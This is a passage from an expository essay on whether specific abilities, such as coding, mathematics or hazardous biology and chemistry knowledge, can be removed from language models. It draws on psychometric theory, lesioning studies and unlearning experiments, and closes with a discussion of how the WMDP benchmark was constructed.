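$$r_{ij} = \frac{N p_i p_j}{\sqrt{N p_i}\,\sqrt{N p_j}} = \sqrt{p_i}\,\sqrt{p_j}.$$

A single general factor with loadings $\sqrt{p_i}$ implies the same correlations, so two tests that load 0.87 on a general factor could each be using about 76 per cent of the bonds. *Measuring mental capacity* compares a modern version of the bonds model with Spearman's model and concludes that the two are statistically indistinguishable, although they give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

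They also imply different things about removal. If mathematics and coding each use 76 per cent of the bonds, deleting every bond that coding uses also deletes 76 per cent of the bonds that mathematics uses. A developer who wants to spare mathematics entirely can delete only the 24 per cent of coding's bonds that mathematics doesn't use. If each test used only a fifth of the bonds, deleting all of coding's bonds would delete a fifth of those that mathematics uses. On this theory, the correlation between tests indicates how much removing one ability would damage the other, so this theory is the most favourable case for the developer's argument.

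Psychologists have mostly rejected Thomson's theory of bonds as an account of people, partly because of evidence about the effects of brain damage. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reports three objections by Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, although they should need few bonds. Repeating a list of digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating it backwards, although the two tasks should share many bonds. Brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, although the theory predicts general ones. *A gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) reports that Thomson disavowed any claim that bonds describe how the mind physically works.

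### Abilities that helped one another grow

The other theory, mutualism, holds that skills help one another grow, as fractions and algebra do for a pupil. Van der Maas and colleagues compare the mind to a lake. If lakes with clean water also tend to have more kinds of plants and fish, a hidden "lake quality" need not produce all three, because the parts of an ecosystem affect one another.

In their model, each ability $x_i$ grows towards a limit $K_i$, and the other abilities help it grow:

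$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \ne i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the speed of growth and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and drew all the limits independently, so nobody had a built-in general advantage. When every $M_{ij}$ was zero, the abilities were uncorrelated. When every $M_{ij}$ was 0.05, the abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor explained the correlations well.

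One can calculate from this what a removal would do. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \ne i} M_{ij}\,x_j.$$

With every limit at 3, the average in the simulation, each ability settles at 12, since $3 + 15 \times 0.05 \times 12 = 12$. If the help continues after the abilities have grown, removing one leaves each of the other fifteen with help from only 14, and they fall to 10. If the help mattered only during growth, the other fifteen stay at 12. Van der Maas and colleagues use this second possibility to explain why brain damage can impair one ability and spare another that correlates highly with it. For example, short-term memory is essential while someone is learning a skill, but may play no part once the skill is automatic.

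For language models, this suggests that the method of removal matters. Filtering code out of the training data removes the help coding gives while mathematical ability is still developing, whereas deleting coding ability from a finished model may come too late to harm mathematical ability. In the simple version above, mathematics would reach 10 in the first case and stay at 12 in the second, although the correlation between the two abilities across ordinary models would be the same.

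Mutualism also makes loadings hard to interpret. In another simulation, van der Maas and colleagues first let one ability strongly help all the others, then had all the others strongly help it instead. The ability had the highest loading both times, but preventing it from developing would hold the others back far more in the first case. A composite mathematics test had the highest loading in Ilić and Gignac's sample of models, and that alone doesn't show whether removing mathematics would damage much else.

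### Dissociations

Neuropsychologists have better evidence about the parts of a single mind, because they study what people lose after brain damage. In a *single dissociation*, a patient does worse on one task after the damage but not on another. This is weak evidence for separate parts, because the impaired task may be harder. If damage reduced a general resource, such as attention, a patient might fail at algebra and still manage simple sums.

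A *double dissociation* requires a second case with the opposite pattern, in which performance drops on the second task but not the first. Difficulty alone can't explain both cases, since performance on the harder task should drop first each time. The classic example comes from aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases but understand others relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but with little content, and they understand others poorly.

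A developer who wants to remove coding and keep mathematics may not need a double dissociation. The model has to retain mathematics when it loses coding, even if it could never lose mathematics without losing coding too. The double dissociation matters for the further claim that each ability has its own part of the model.

Crossed deficits are not conclusive evidence that two abilities use separate components. Suppose mathematics depends 70 per cent on component P and 30 per cent on component Q, while coding depends 30 per cent on P and 70 per cent on Q. Destroying P hurts mathematics more and destroying Q hurts coding more, even though both tasks use both components. A developer who destroyed Q to remove coding would keep 30 per cent of coding and lose 30 per cent of mathematics.

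In 1993, the psychologists David Plaut and Tim Shallice found crossed deficits in a small neural network they had trained to turn written words into meanings. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning hurt performance on abstract words more, while severe damage to the connections that cleaned up the resulting meaning hurt performance on concrete words more. The network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries et al., 2026) cites this work as showing that graded damage can produce crossed deficits without separate modules. To show that two abilities depend on separate parts, researchers therefore also have to check how much of the spared ability survives.

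### Giving language models aphasia

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) damaged language models to imitate aphasia. They compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains 64 sub-networks, or experts, and uses eight of them for each token. They trained copies of each model on transcripts of patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and noted which components contributed most. Then they disabled up to 2 per cent of those components in the original models and gave the models the text-based parts of a clinical language test.

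Disabling these components did more harm than disabling the same number at random. The Broca-linked and Wernicke-linked lesions lowered the score by similar amounts in the ordinary model, but the Wernicke-linked lesion lowered it more in the mixture-of-experts model. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that language functions are easier to separate in mixture-of-experts models. They may be right, but the test gives only one overall score. A larger drop in that score shows that one lesion was more severe, but doesn't show that the two lesions impaired different abilities.

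Roll and colleagues recorded individual symptoms, so their results can show crossed deficits. They set some or all of the weights to zero in one part of one layer, in five models of about a billion parameters, and scored 112,426 of the resulting outputs. Damage to the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, tended to produce vague, repetitive or off-topic text. Damage to the attention parts, which carry information between tokens, produced relatively more problems with fluency and word sounds. This crossed pattern was faint. The distance between the two symptom profiles averaged 3.7 percentage points, rising to about 8 when the researchers zeroed all the weights in the part. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, so the absence of symptoms after a small lesion is poor evidence that the damaged part had no role.

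### The same deficit, located twice

If Broca-like speech comes from damage to one particular part of a model, it shouldn't matter which task a researcher uses to find that part. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tests this directly in eleven models with up to 13 billion parameters. It uses two tasks that clinicians give to patients: retelling the story of Cinderella and explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

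They looked for the attention heads (small units within the attention layers) behind each deficit. First they switched off each head one at a time and used a classifier, trained mainly on real transcripts, to measure how much the model's answer then resembled the speech of patients with a given type of aphasia. Next they switched off heads together, in order of that score, until the classifier gave the type a probability above one half. Finally they switched heads back on wherever the probability stayed above one half. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target.

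The researchers compared the two tasks in one model from each of four families, which gave nine pairs of lesions for the same target. Seven of the pairs shared heads, and five shared more than chance would explain. But switching off only the shared heads never produced the deficit on either task. Only one of the 18 lesions in these pairs worked on both tasks. Switching off both lesions at once mostly produced gibberish.

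The figures for Llama-2-13B-chat can be read like Campbell and Fiske's matrix, with the type of aphasia as the trait and the task as the method. The percentages are shares of the smaller lesion.

| Lesions compared | Heads in common |
|---|---|
| **Broca, Cinderella and sandwich** | 28 (32%) |
| **Wernicke, Cinderella and sandwich** | 24 (36%) |
| **Broca and Wernicke, Cinderella** | 37 (37%) |
| **Broca and Wernicke, sandwich** | 30 (45%) |

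Lesions for different deficits on the same task overlapped slightly more than lesions for the same deficit on different tasks. Campbell and Fiske would count this as a failure of discriminant validity, although it concerns the location of the damage rather than test scores. But the differences are small, and some of the overlap is an artefact, because many heads had no effect when switched off alone and the search added such heads in a fixed order.

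The damage was also far less specific than the names suggest. The median score on 15 short questions on comprehension and repetition was 8.5 for intact models and 4 for damaged ones. Every successful lesion in the two Llama models reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about world history from about 70 per cent to roughly the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Because these lesions impaired knowledge of history as well as grammar, they don't show a dissociation between the two.

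These results count against the idea that each deficit has its own set of heads. They don't rule out a part shared by both tasks, because each search had to change only one answer and could exploit incidental features of that answer. In one small model, the researchers combined the two lesions for aphasia of any type and pruned the result to 16 heads. Lesioning those heads produced aphasia-like speech on both tasks. A search that used many prompts from the start might find more such sets.

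The same researchers got more general effects without switching anything off. They computed the average difference between a model's activations on patients' and healthy speakers' transcripts, then added this difference to the activations while the model wrote. On prompts they hadn't used to tune the method, at least one of two experts judged 44 of 76 answers Broca-like after the Broca change, compared with 13 of 77 after the Wernicke change. At least one expert judged 9 of 76 answers Wernicke-like after the Broca change, compared with 44 of 77 after the Wernicke change.

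The two changes produced this clear crossed pattern even though they largely overlapped. Their median cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.79 and 0.90 in every model and task. Plaut and Shallice's objection therefore applies to large language models too, because two similar changes can produce different deficits.

### Using factors to choose experiments

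Factor analysis can still suggest which removals are worth trying. Haznitrama and colleagues found that a mathematics competition and three coding tests loaded on one factor. If that factor reflects shared parts of the model, removing coding ability should also lower the competition score. If it reflects training budgets, the competition score may not fall. Ilić and Gignac's two sets of elementary mathematics questions correlated at only 0.35. A team could use one set to guide a removal and the other to test it, to learn whether "elementary mathematics" is a single target.

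Researchers could also apply the method to one model at a time. Borsboom and colleagues mention a technique of Raymond Cattell's in which a psychologist tests one person repeatedly and analyses how the scores rise and fall together. A finished model doesn't vary in this way, but researchers can create variation by damaging a fresh copy in a different random place each time, perhaps several hundred times, and recording how far every test score falls. The damage should be similarly severe each time, because differences in severity would otherwise produce a general factor, just as differences in budget do. Tests whose scores repeatedly fell together would be good candidates for a shared part, and researchers could check this with a targeted removal.

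## Mathematics and coding under ablation

Random damage can suggest which skills share parts of a model, but a developer wants to know the effect of removing one chosen skill. Researchers record this in a *damage matrix*, a table with one row for each removed capability and one column for each tested capability. Each cell shows how far a test score fell. The numbers in this example are invented and are in percentage points.

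| Removed | Mathematics test | Coding test | History test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | 60 | 5 | 2 |
| **Coding** | 25 | 65 | 3 |
| **History** | 30 | 28 | 32 |

Removing mathematics barely affected the other test scores, so mathematics is separable in this model. Removing coding lowered the coding score far more than the mathematics score, but mathematics still fell by 25 points, so coding can't be removed cleanly. The attempt to remove history lowered every score by about the same amount, so it damaged something that all the tests depend on. A double dissociation between mathematics and coding would require that removing either skill lower its own score and leave the other largely intact.

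Deleting any large set of weights does some harm. A careful study therefore also makes a control deletion of the same size elsewhere in the model and subtracts the damage it does:

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = (\text{fall on test } j \text{ after removing } i) - (\text{fall on test } j \text{ after the control deletion}).$$

### Removals that claim to be selective

Pochinkov and Schoots pruned OPT-6.7B, a model from 2022, to remove its coding ability, and measured how often it still predicted the next token correctly. When pruning reduced its accuracy on code by about 80 per cent, its accuracy on general text fell by about 20 per cent. When accuracy on code fell by only 35 per cent, accuracy on general text fell by about 5 per cent. Python was harder to separate from code in general than code was from general text. They did not measure mathematics separately, and general text covers so many subjects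 that the model could have lost most of its mathematics without much effect on the average.

How cleanly a skill can be removed also depends on the model. In three of four smaller models, deleting feed-forward neurons separated code from general text better than deleting attention neurons did. The exception was Pythia, whose skills were also harder to separate overall. Pythia was the only one of the four trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training. If dropout is the reason for the difference, the same skill could be easier to remove from one model than from another with the same abilities.

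Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried to remove mathematics and coding separately, keeping the other skill each time. They represented mathematics by the word problems of GSM8K and coding by MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Their four models ranged from 2 to 70 billion parameters, so this is one of the few experiments on a model well above 8 billion. In their tests, Pochinkov and Schoots's pruning method removed mathematics and spared coding, but when the target was coding, the models produced nonsense after losing just 0.01 per cent of their neurons. Li, Sun and Weng suspect that the two skills share neurons.

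Their most successful method blocks answers without changing the weights. It records the activations of the feed-forward neurons on prompts from the forget set and computes each neuron's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. These define a box in which every neuron's activation lies between $\mu - \alpha\sigma$ and $\mu + \alpha\sigma$. If the activations on a new prompt fall inside the box, the system stops the answer and tells the user that the query is not valid. In Llama-3-8B, a box with $\alpha$ between 15 and 20 contained essentially all the mathematics prompts and none of the coding prompts. In the best of three runs, most removals reduced the target score by over 80 per cent and the other scores by less than 10 per cent.

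A filter can tell MBPP prompts from GSM8K prompts because the model processes them differently. The model behind the filter can still do both, so this is not evidence that the abilities are separate. The filter might also fail to recognize a coding request in an unusual format.

Li, Sun and Weng's second method shifts each neuron's value towards what is typical of the retain set. They used both methods to produce full damage matrices for seven languages in Llama-3-8B. With the second method, removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also did considerable damage to at least one other language. The box method did much less damage to other languages. Since the model was the same, a damage matrix evidently depends on the removal method as well as the model.

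In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) changed the weights themselves. They prompted Llama-3-8B with MBPP exercises, collected 1,009 of its answers, and used them to train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that can be added to a model or subtracted from it. Subtracting this adapter makes the model worse at coding. They then trained a second adapter on GSM8K problems, added it to restore mathematics, and subtracted another coding adapter. The table compares the result with other methods they tried, by percentage of problems solved.

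| Method | Coding (MBPP) | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 69.3 | 74.4 |
| **RMU** | 20.6 | 74.6 |
| **Ext-Sub, another adapter method** | 6.6 | 55.3 |
| **One subtraction, trained on MBPP's own solutions** | 1.9 | 65.2 |
| **Reveal and Release** | 0.3 | 65.1 |

Mathematics fell by 9 points when Xie and colleagues removed coding, even though they had trained the model on GSM8K to protect it. The standard error was a little over 1 point on each score, yet they conclude that they removed coding without sacrificing unrelated skills. RMU, which pushes activations in an arbitrary direction, removed 70 per cent of the coding score without lowering the mathematics score. The three methods that removed over 90 per cent all lowered mathematics by between 9 and 19 points. Perhaps the last part of coding to be removed is also used in mathematics. It is equally possible that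 subtracting large adapters damages a model in general, and a control subtraction would have helped to settle this.

The coding and mathematics adapters changed the weights in largely unrelated directions, with an average overlap score of 0.04. Xie and colleagues describe the score as running from 0 to 1, but for the eight directions they compared in each layer, the formula can't give more than about 0.35. Removing coding still harmed mathematics, so low overlap between two adapters doesn't guarantee that a developer can remove one skill without harming the other.

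### Twenty-four removals from one small model

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, removed 24 abilities, one at a time, from a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. For each ability they had a few hundred questions $x$, each with a correct answer $y^+$ and a wrong answer $y^-$. They trained an adapter to minimise

$$\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x),$$

with penalties for affecting general text and for making large or widespread changes. The aim was a model that finds both answers equally likely.

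Ablation appeared to remove mathematical computation very cleanly. Its score fell from 100 per cent to 0, while the average score on separate test questions for all 24 abilities rose from 49.7 to 51.6 per cent. Common sense was much harder to isolate. Its score fell from 94.9 to 56.4 per cent, and the average fell to 37.9 per cent.

A score of 0 is suspicious, though, because a model that couldn't calculate at all would still assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one about half the time. An edited model that consistently favours the wrong answer can probably still distinguish the two. The formula encourages this, because the quantity it minimises keeps falling after the two probabilities become equal.

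The average is also a weak check on collateral damage, because it would fall by about 4 points at most if one of the 24 abilities disappeared entirely. Fu and colleagues tested each edited model on all 24 abilities, which did not include coding, but they report only the averages and not how each edit affected each ability.

### Neurons for languages and code, but not for school subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, measured how far individual neurons specialise. For each feed-forward neuron $n$ they computed the average size of its activation, $M_{d,n}$, on text from each domain $d$, and then the share of the total that each domain accounts for:

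$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}.$$

With four domains, a neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each. Armstrong and colleagues counted a neuron as strongly selective if its share for one domain exceeded 0.60. They compared four groups of school subjects (quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science) and, separately, English, Spanish, Chinese and code. The three models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters each and 939,008 feed-forward neurons in total. No neuron was strongly selective for a group of subjects, while between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of each model's neurons were strongly selective for a language or for code.

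They then switched off the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest share for each domain, and used a random 2 per cent as the control. They spared the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest activity overall, because deleting those harms everything. (Pruning a few such neurons could also explain the nonsense in Li, Sun and Weng's experiment, without any special link between coding and mathematics.)

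For languages and code, the damage matrix was almost perfectly diagonal. In Mistral-7B, loss on the targeted kind of text rose by 3.37 nats on average, which cut the typical probability of the correct next token to about a thirtieth of its previous value, while the average effect on other kinds of text was close to zero. For subjects, the damage was 12 to 18 percentage points on the targeted group and 3 to 8 points on the others. Armstrong and colleagues call the matrix for subjects flat and put the ratio of targeted to other damage at no more than 2.4. Their averages imply a ratio of nearly 4 in at least one model, so the matrix may be less flat than they say.

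A simple classifier could still identify a question's subject from the model's activations more than 85 per cent of the time. A model's activations can therefore show that a question is about biology even if the model has no neurons set aside for biology. The box filter uses this kind of information.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese text and Python programs consist largely of different tokens, so training on one mostly adjusts different neurons from training on the other. Questions about cells and questions about differential equations are both written in academic English, so training on either adjusts mostly the same neurons. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that removability depends more on vocabulary than on subject matter.

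The experiment doesn't isolate that cause because the two comparisons also used different kinds of test. Armstrong and colleagues scored subjects by multiple-choice accuracy, and languages and code by how well the model predicted running text. A model that can no longer produce Chinese characters will predict Chinese text very badly, even if it still understands Chinese. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers, where the model chooses its output, which fits this explanation. Multiple-choice questions in any subject require reading the options and picking a letter, so damage to those steps would lower scores in every subject. Part of the contrast may therefore be what Campbell and Fiske call method variance. Armstrong and colleagues could separate the two causes by measuring prediction loss on biology and mathematics textbooks, and by asking multiple-choice questions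 in Spanish and Chinese.

The GSM8K results avoid part of this problem because every deletion is scored on the same test. Compared with the random deletion, switching off the code neurons lowered GSM8K accuracy by 17.3 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 24.0 in Llama-3.2-3B and 16.0 in Mistral-7B. Although the problems are in English, switching off the English neurons lowered accuracy by only 2.0 points in Mistral and not at all in Qwen. Llama, however, lost 13.3 points without its English neurons and 10.0 without its Chinese ones. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Llama learned some of its mathematics from Chinese text, but they couldn't check this because they had no record of its training data.

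### Half a per cent of the weights

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, deleted individual weights instead of whole neurons. They estimated how much each weight $\theta_p$ matters for a body of text by multiplying it by the slope of the loss:

$$I(\theta_p) = \sum_{d} \left| \theta_p \sum_{x \in d} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_p} \right|,$$

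where $d$ runs over the parts of the text, such as one programming language. The product approximates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. They took the top 0.5 per cent of weights for code and left out any that were also in the top 0.5 per cent for Wikipedia articles. The control deletion took the same number of weights from each part of the network, with similar magnitudes.

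Deleting the selected weights reduced scores on HumanEval, a test of 164 Python programming problems, to zero in all three models. The effect on GSM8K varied much more.

| Model | HumanEval, before and after | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, code weights deleted | GSM8K, control deletion | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 62.8 → 0.0 | 81.5 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 56.5 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 38.4 → 0.0 | 54.0 | 32.0 | 39.0 | 7.0 |
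| **Llama-3.2-3B** | 48.8 → 0.0 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 63.5 | 8.0 |

Scores on HellaSwag, the test of common sense, fell by about 10 points in Llama-3.1-8B and by less than 2 in the other models. Kum and colleagues seem right to describe the selected weights as "code-biased rather than code-exclusive".

Kum and colleagues selected the weights using programs in ten languages other than Python, so the damage reached a language they had left out. However, a program fails HumanEval if any part of it is wrong, so a model that had lost only the ability to use brackets and indentation correctly could score zero while still understanding algorithms. The researchers didn't ask their models to explain or debug a program.

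They also repeated the selection after compressing each model or training it slightly differently. The new selection typically contained only about 60 per cent of the original weights, and in one case 22 per cent. When they changed only the sample of text, over 92 per cent stayed the same. Yet deleting the original weights from the altered models still reduced HumanEval scores to zero or near zero in nearly all of the 21 cases. Deleting these weights is therefore enough to disable code writing, but they are probably not the only set for which this is true.

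### Why the results differ

The studies use the words "coding" and "mathematics" for quite different collections of text.

| Study | Data for what to remove | Data for what to keep | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pochinkov and Schoots | GitHub code in many languages | General text with most code filtered out | Next-token accuracy on both |
| Li, Sun and Weng | MBPP or GSM8K | The other of the two (the box needs none) | New MBPP and GSM8K problems, MMLU |
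| Xie and colleagues | The model's own answers to MBPP exercises | GSM8K | New MBPP and GSM8K problems |
| Fu and colleagues | Mathematical questions with one right and one wrong answer | General text | New questions of the same kind, average over 24 abilities |
| Armstrong and colleagues | MBPP for code, exam questions for quantitative subjects | English, Spanish and Chinese text, or other exam subjects | Prediction loss for code, multiple choice for subjects, GSM8K |
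| Kum and colleagues | Code in ten languages, without Python | Wikipedia articles in six languages | HumanEval, GSM8K, HellaSwag |

One obvious difference between the studies is whether they tried to preserve mathematics. The two that deleted code neurons or weights did not. Xie and colleagues did, by training on GSM8K, and they tested on the same benchmark, so their result shows how much of GSM8K performance a developer can deliberately preserve. Their model still lost 9 points, and its loss on mathematics in general may be larger, because the extra training could have restored the style of GSM8K answers specifically. A second mathematics benchmark not used in training would have been a better test.

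The data for what to keep probably also affect which neurons are labelled as code neurons. Armstrong and colleagues compared code with prose in three languages, and Kum and colleagues compared it with encyclopedia articles. Neither comparison included much mathematics. A neuron that responds to digits, operators and brackets would look like a code neuron in both studies, because only the code contains many of them. Li, Sun and Weng examined two neurons in Gemma-2B that respond strongly to programming keywords and operators, and found that both also respond to numbers. Some of the damage to mathematics may therefore come from removing mathematics neurons that were mislabelled as code neurons. Adding equations and worked solutions to the comparison text would show how much.

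Differences between models explain only some of the variation. Kum and colleagues used the same method for every model, and Llama-3.1-8B lost about seven times as much mathematics as the other two. But the two deletion studies also share two models, and their results differ for both. The excess loss in Llama-3.2-3B was 24.0 points when Armstrong and colleagues switched off code neurons and 8.0 when Kum and colleagues deleted code weights. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 16.0 and 7.0. The intact Llama-3.2-3B also scored differently, with 37.3 per cent in one study and 68.5 in the other, perhaps partly because Armstrong and colleagues cut answers off after 256 tokens.

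The deletions may also have differed in severity. Armstrong and colleagues didn't check whether their models could still write working programs, so it is unclear whether they removed more or less coding ability than Kum and colleagues. A fair comparison would first match the methods on how much coding ability they remove, then compare their effects on mathematics.

Some of these differences could be noise. Armstrong and colleagues used 150 GSM8K problems and a single random deletion, which raised Qwen's score from 30.7 to 36.0, presumably by chance. A drop of 16 points or more is too large to dismiss as chance, but an excess of 7 or 8 points is less secure. All of Kum and colleagues' GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests that they used 200 problems. The standard error of a difference between two such scores is then close to 5 points, or somewhat less because both models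 answered the same problems. However, Kum and colleagues also tried deletions of 0.1, 0.25 and 1 per cent, and deleting code weights hurt mathematics more than the control did in all twelve combinations of deletion size and model. The excess ranged from 3 to 14 points in Mistral and from 5 to 15 in Llama-3.2-3B. These aren't twelve independent experiments, since the larger deletions largely contain the smaller ones, but the harm to mathematics looks real.

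The size of this loss is uncertain, and training can apparently change it. After Kum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 500 general instructions, the excess loss from deleting half a per cent of the weights was 17 points instead of 8. None of these studies removed nearly all coding ability from a model's weights and left mathematics intact. RMU came closest, but the model still solved a fifth of the coding exercises. The only evidence that mathematics can be removed without coding is the pruning baseline that removed performance on GSM8K and preserved it on MBPP. These results look more like a one-way dependence than two separate skills, but this conclusion is tentative because nobody has tested both removals with proper controls.

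### Is mathematics one target?

Nearly all the evidence about mathematics in these experiments comes from GSM8K, a set of short word problems. A drop in GSM8K score could mean that a model calculates worse, reads worse, or loses track of a procedure with several steps.

*On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2025) compares how three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters represent different kinds of input. The arithmetic set contained equations such as 3\*1−2 and similar equations spelled out in words. The language set contained ordinary text in five languages and questions with numerical answers that need no calculation, such as the atomic number of hydrogen. A linear classifier separated arithmetic from language perfectly at every layer after the token embedding, but it placed all the GSM8K problems on the language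 side. Those problems also formed a separate cluster from both the equations and the ordinary text.

GSM8K problems didn't move from one region to the other as the model worked, as one might expect if they were just language plus arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues infer that models may do arithmetic in different regions for different formats. The evidence for this is weak, because the same kind of classifier also perfectly separated equations in digits from equations in words, which nobody would call two abilities. The study deleted nothing, so it can't show what the models use these regions for.

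A year later, in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, the same team (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) studied ten tasks in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they paired 500 inputs with altered versions that have a different correct answer. They estimated which connections between the model's components carry the information that matters for the task, and kept the top 2.5 per cent as its circuit.

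To see whether the circuit for task $B$ can also do task $A$, they ran the model on an input for task $A$ and replaced the signals on every connection outside $B$'s circuit with those from the altered input. If $m$ measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer, the score is the average of

$$\frac{m(\text{only } B\text{'s circuit intact}) - m(\text{altered input})}{m(\text{original input}) - m(\text{altered input})}.$$

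A score of 1 means that $B$'s circuit does task $A$ as well as the whole model does, and 0 means that it is no help.

Calculation passed a version of Campbell and Fiske's test. The circuits for calculating in digits and in words were similar, so two methods of measuring one ability agreed. Converting an expression such as 2\*1+3 into words, without calculating it, used a noticeably different circuit even though the input was the same. Circuits for grammar and word meaning also shared little with those for calculation. This is good evidence that simple arithmetic is a coherent ability in these models, at least for expressions with three small numbers and a one-token answer.

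Pupils learn the order of operations as part of arithmetic, but the circuit for deciding which part of an expression to calculate first didn't consistently group with the calculation circuits. Kisako and colleagues think that models may not calculate step by step as people do. The circuit for word problems fell somewhere between those for calculation and for converting expressions. This result is the least reliable, because the models had to answer without written working and got only 11 to 37 per cent of the word problems right.

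A team that sets out to remove "mathematics" could have at least three targets: calculating, solving word problems, and answering exam questions in quantitative subjects, which Armstrong and colleagues define to include physics and formal logic. A removal could succeed with one of these and fail with another, so the apparent success with mathematical computation in *SCALPEL* is compatible with the failure to find neurons for quantitative subjects.

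Deleting code neurons may have lowered GSM8K scores by damaging the model's ability to keep track of named quantities through several steps, while leaving calculation intact. Programs and word problems both require this tracking, but an equation with three numbers hardly does. The deletion may instead have damaged the handling of numbers, in which case accuracy should fall at least as much on bare equations as on word problems. An easy test would be to give the altered models from both deletion studies the same sums in digits, in words and in stories, along with stories of equal length that need no arithmetic.

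## Hazardous chemistry and biology as targets

Textbooks don't define hazardous chemistry or biology, as they roughly do mathematics and coding, so researchers who want to remove such knowledge have to decide question by question what counts. Much of their work relies on the decisions behind one benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP).

### From threat models to questions

Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on WMDP's 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, starting from threat models that list the stages an attacker has to get through. In chemistry, the stages are obtaining materials, making a compound, purifying and checking it, transporting it unnoticed and deploying it. In biology, an attacker forms a plan, then designs, builds and tests an agent, learns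 from the result and tries again. A cyberattack begins with gathering information about the target and ends with keeping control of it after the break-in. The writers drafted questions that an attacker might face at these stages, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

Publishing the most dangerous facts would have helped attackers, so Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of them. In biology, they included published research on making pathogens more dangerous, since anyone trying to develop a new pathogen would probably need it first. In chemistry, where questions on a single topic can range from harmless to very sensitive, they chose questions near the boundary. In cybersecurity, they asked about parts of an attack that are of little use to defenders. Experts then discarded every question they considered sensitive.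 Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive material, and lawyers helped check the whole set against American export controls.

WMDP therefore deliberately leaves out the most worrying knowledge, and its value depends on whether changes in the knowledge it tests match changes in the knowledge it omits. Li and colleagues checked this with 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that unlearning affected more than the model's answers to the published questions. But both sets were written through the same process and share a format and field, so some of the agreement may come from those similarities. Li and colleagues ran no such check for chemistry.

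The forget sets are separate from the test questions. Li and colleagues chose the GitHub passages on cyberattacks by searching for keywords and having a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for practical detail, then keeping those that scored 9 or more. The biology forget set includes the papers that the question writers drew on, so the model trains on the sources of some of the answers, and the biology test is not fully independent of the forget set.

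### A chemistry test without a chemistry removal

Li and colleagues applied unlearning to biology and cybersecurity but not to chemistry. They considered the chemistry questions useful for measuring hazard, but were less certain that the benefit of removing this knowledge would outweigh the damage to a model's general abilities. They don't specify the damage, but the test's make-up suggests that the model might become a poor chemistry tutor, because the largest category, with 127 of the 408 questions, covers the basic science of the materials and their properties.

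A set of questions can thus be a sensible measure and a bad target. The chemistry questions also cover the stages very unevenly, with 78 on synthesis, 41 on sourcing, 19 on purification and only 15 on avoiding detection. An average over all of them can hide an entire stage. Suppose a removal leaves a model guessing at random on everything except purification, where it still answers all 19 questions correctly. Its average is

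$$\frac{19 + 0.25 \times 389}{408} \approx 0.285,$$

which looks like guessing. Somebody who needed help only with purification would have lost nothing. Scoring each stage separately would be better, but 15 questions are too few for a reliable score. For a model that gets about half of them right, the standard error is 13 percentage points.

### Guessing the answer

A lower score on a multiple-choice test means lost knowledge only if the earlier score came from knowledge. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) removed individual facts from Llama-3.1-8B, then tried to bring them back by training the model on other facts from the same field. Accuracy recovered on some cybersecurity questions, but they suspected that the model was partly guessing. The correct answer was the longest option in 52 per cent of the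 questions on which accuracy rose, compared with 14 per cent of the rest.

Those percentages represent 11 of 21 questions and 1 of 7. If length made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about one time in eleven. Sondej and Yang also found the pattern by asking a language model to look for one in the same questions, so it is only a hint. Wording can give an answer away too. One question asks what the "max_len" option does in a software-testing tool, and someone who has never used the tool could work out the right answer, that it sets the maximum length of a test input.

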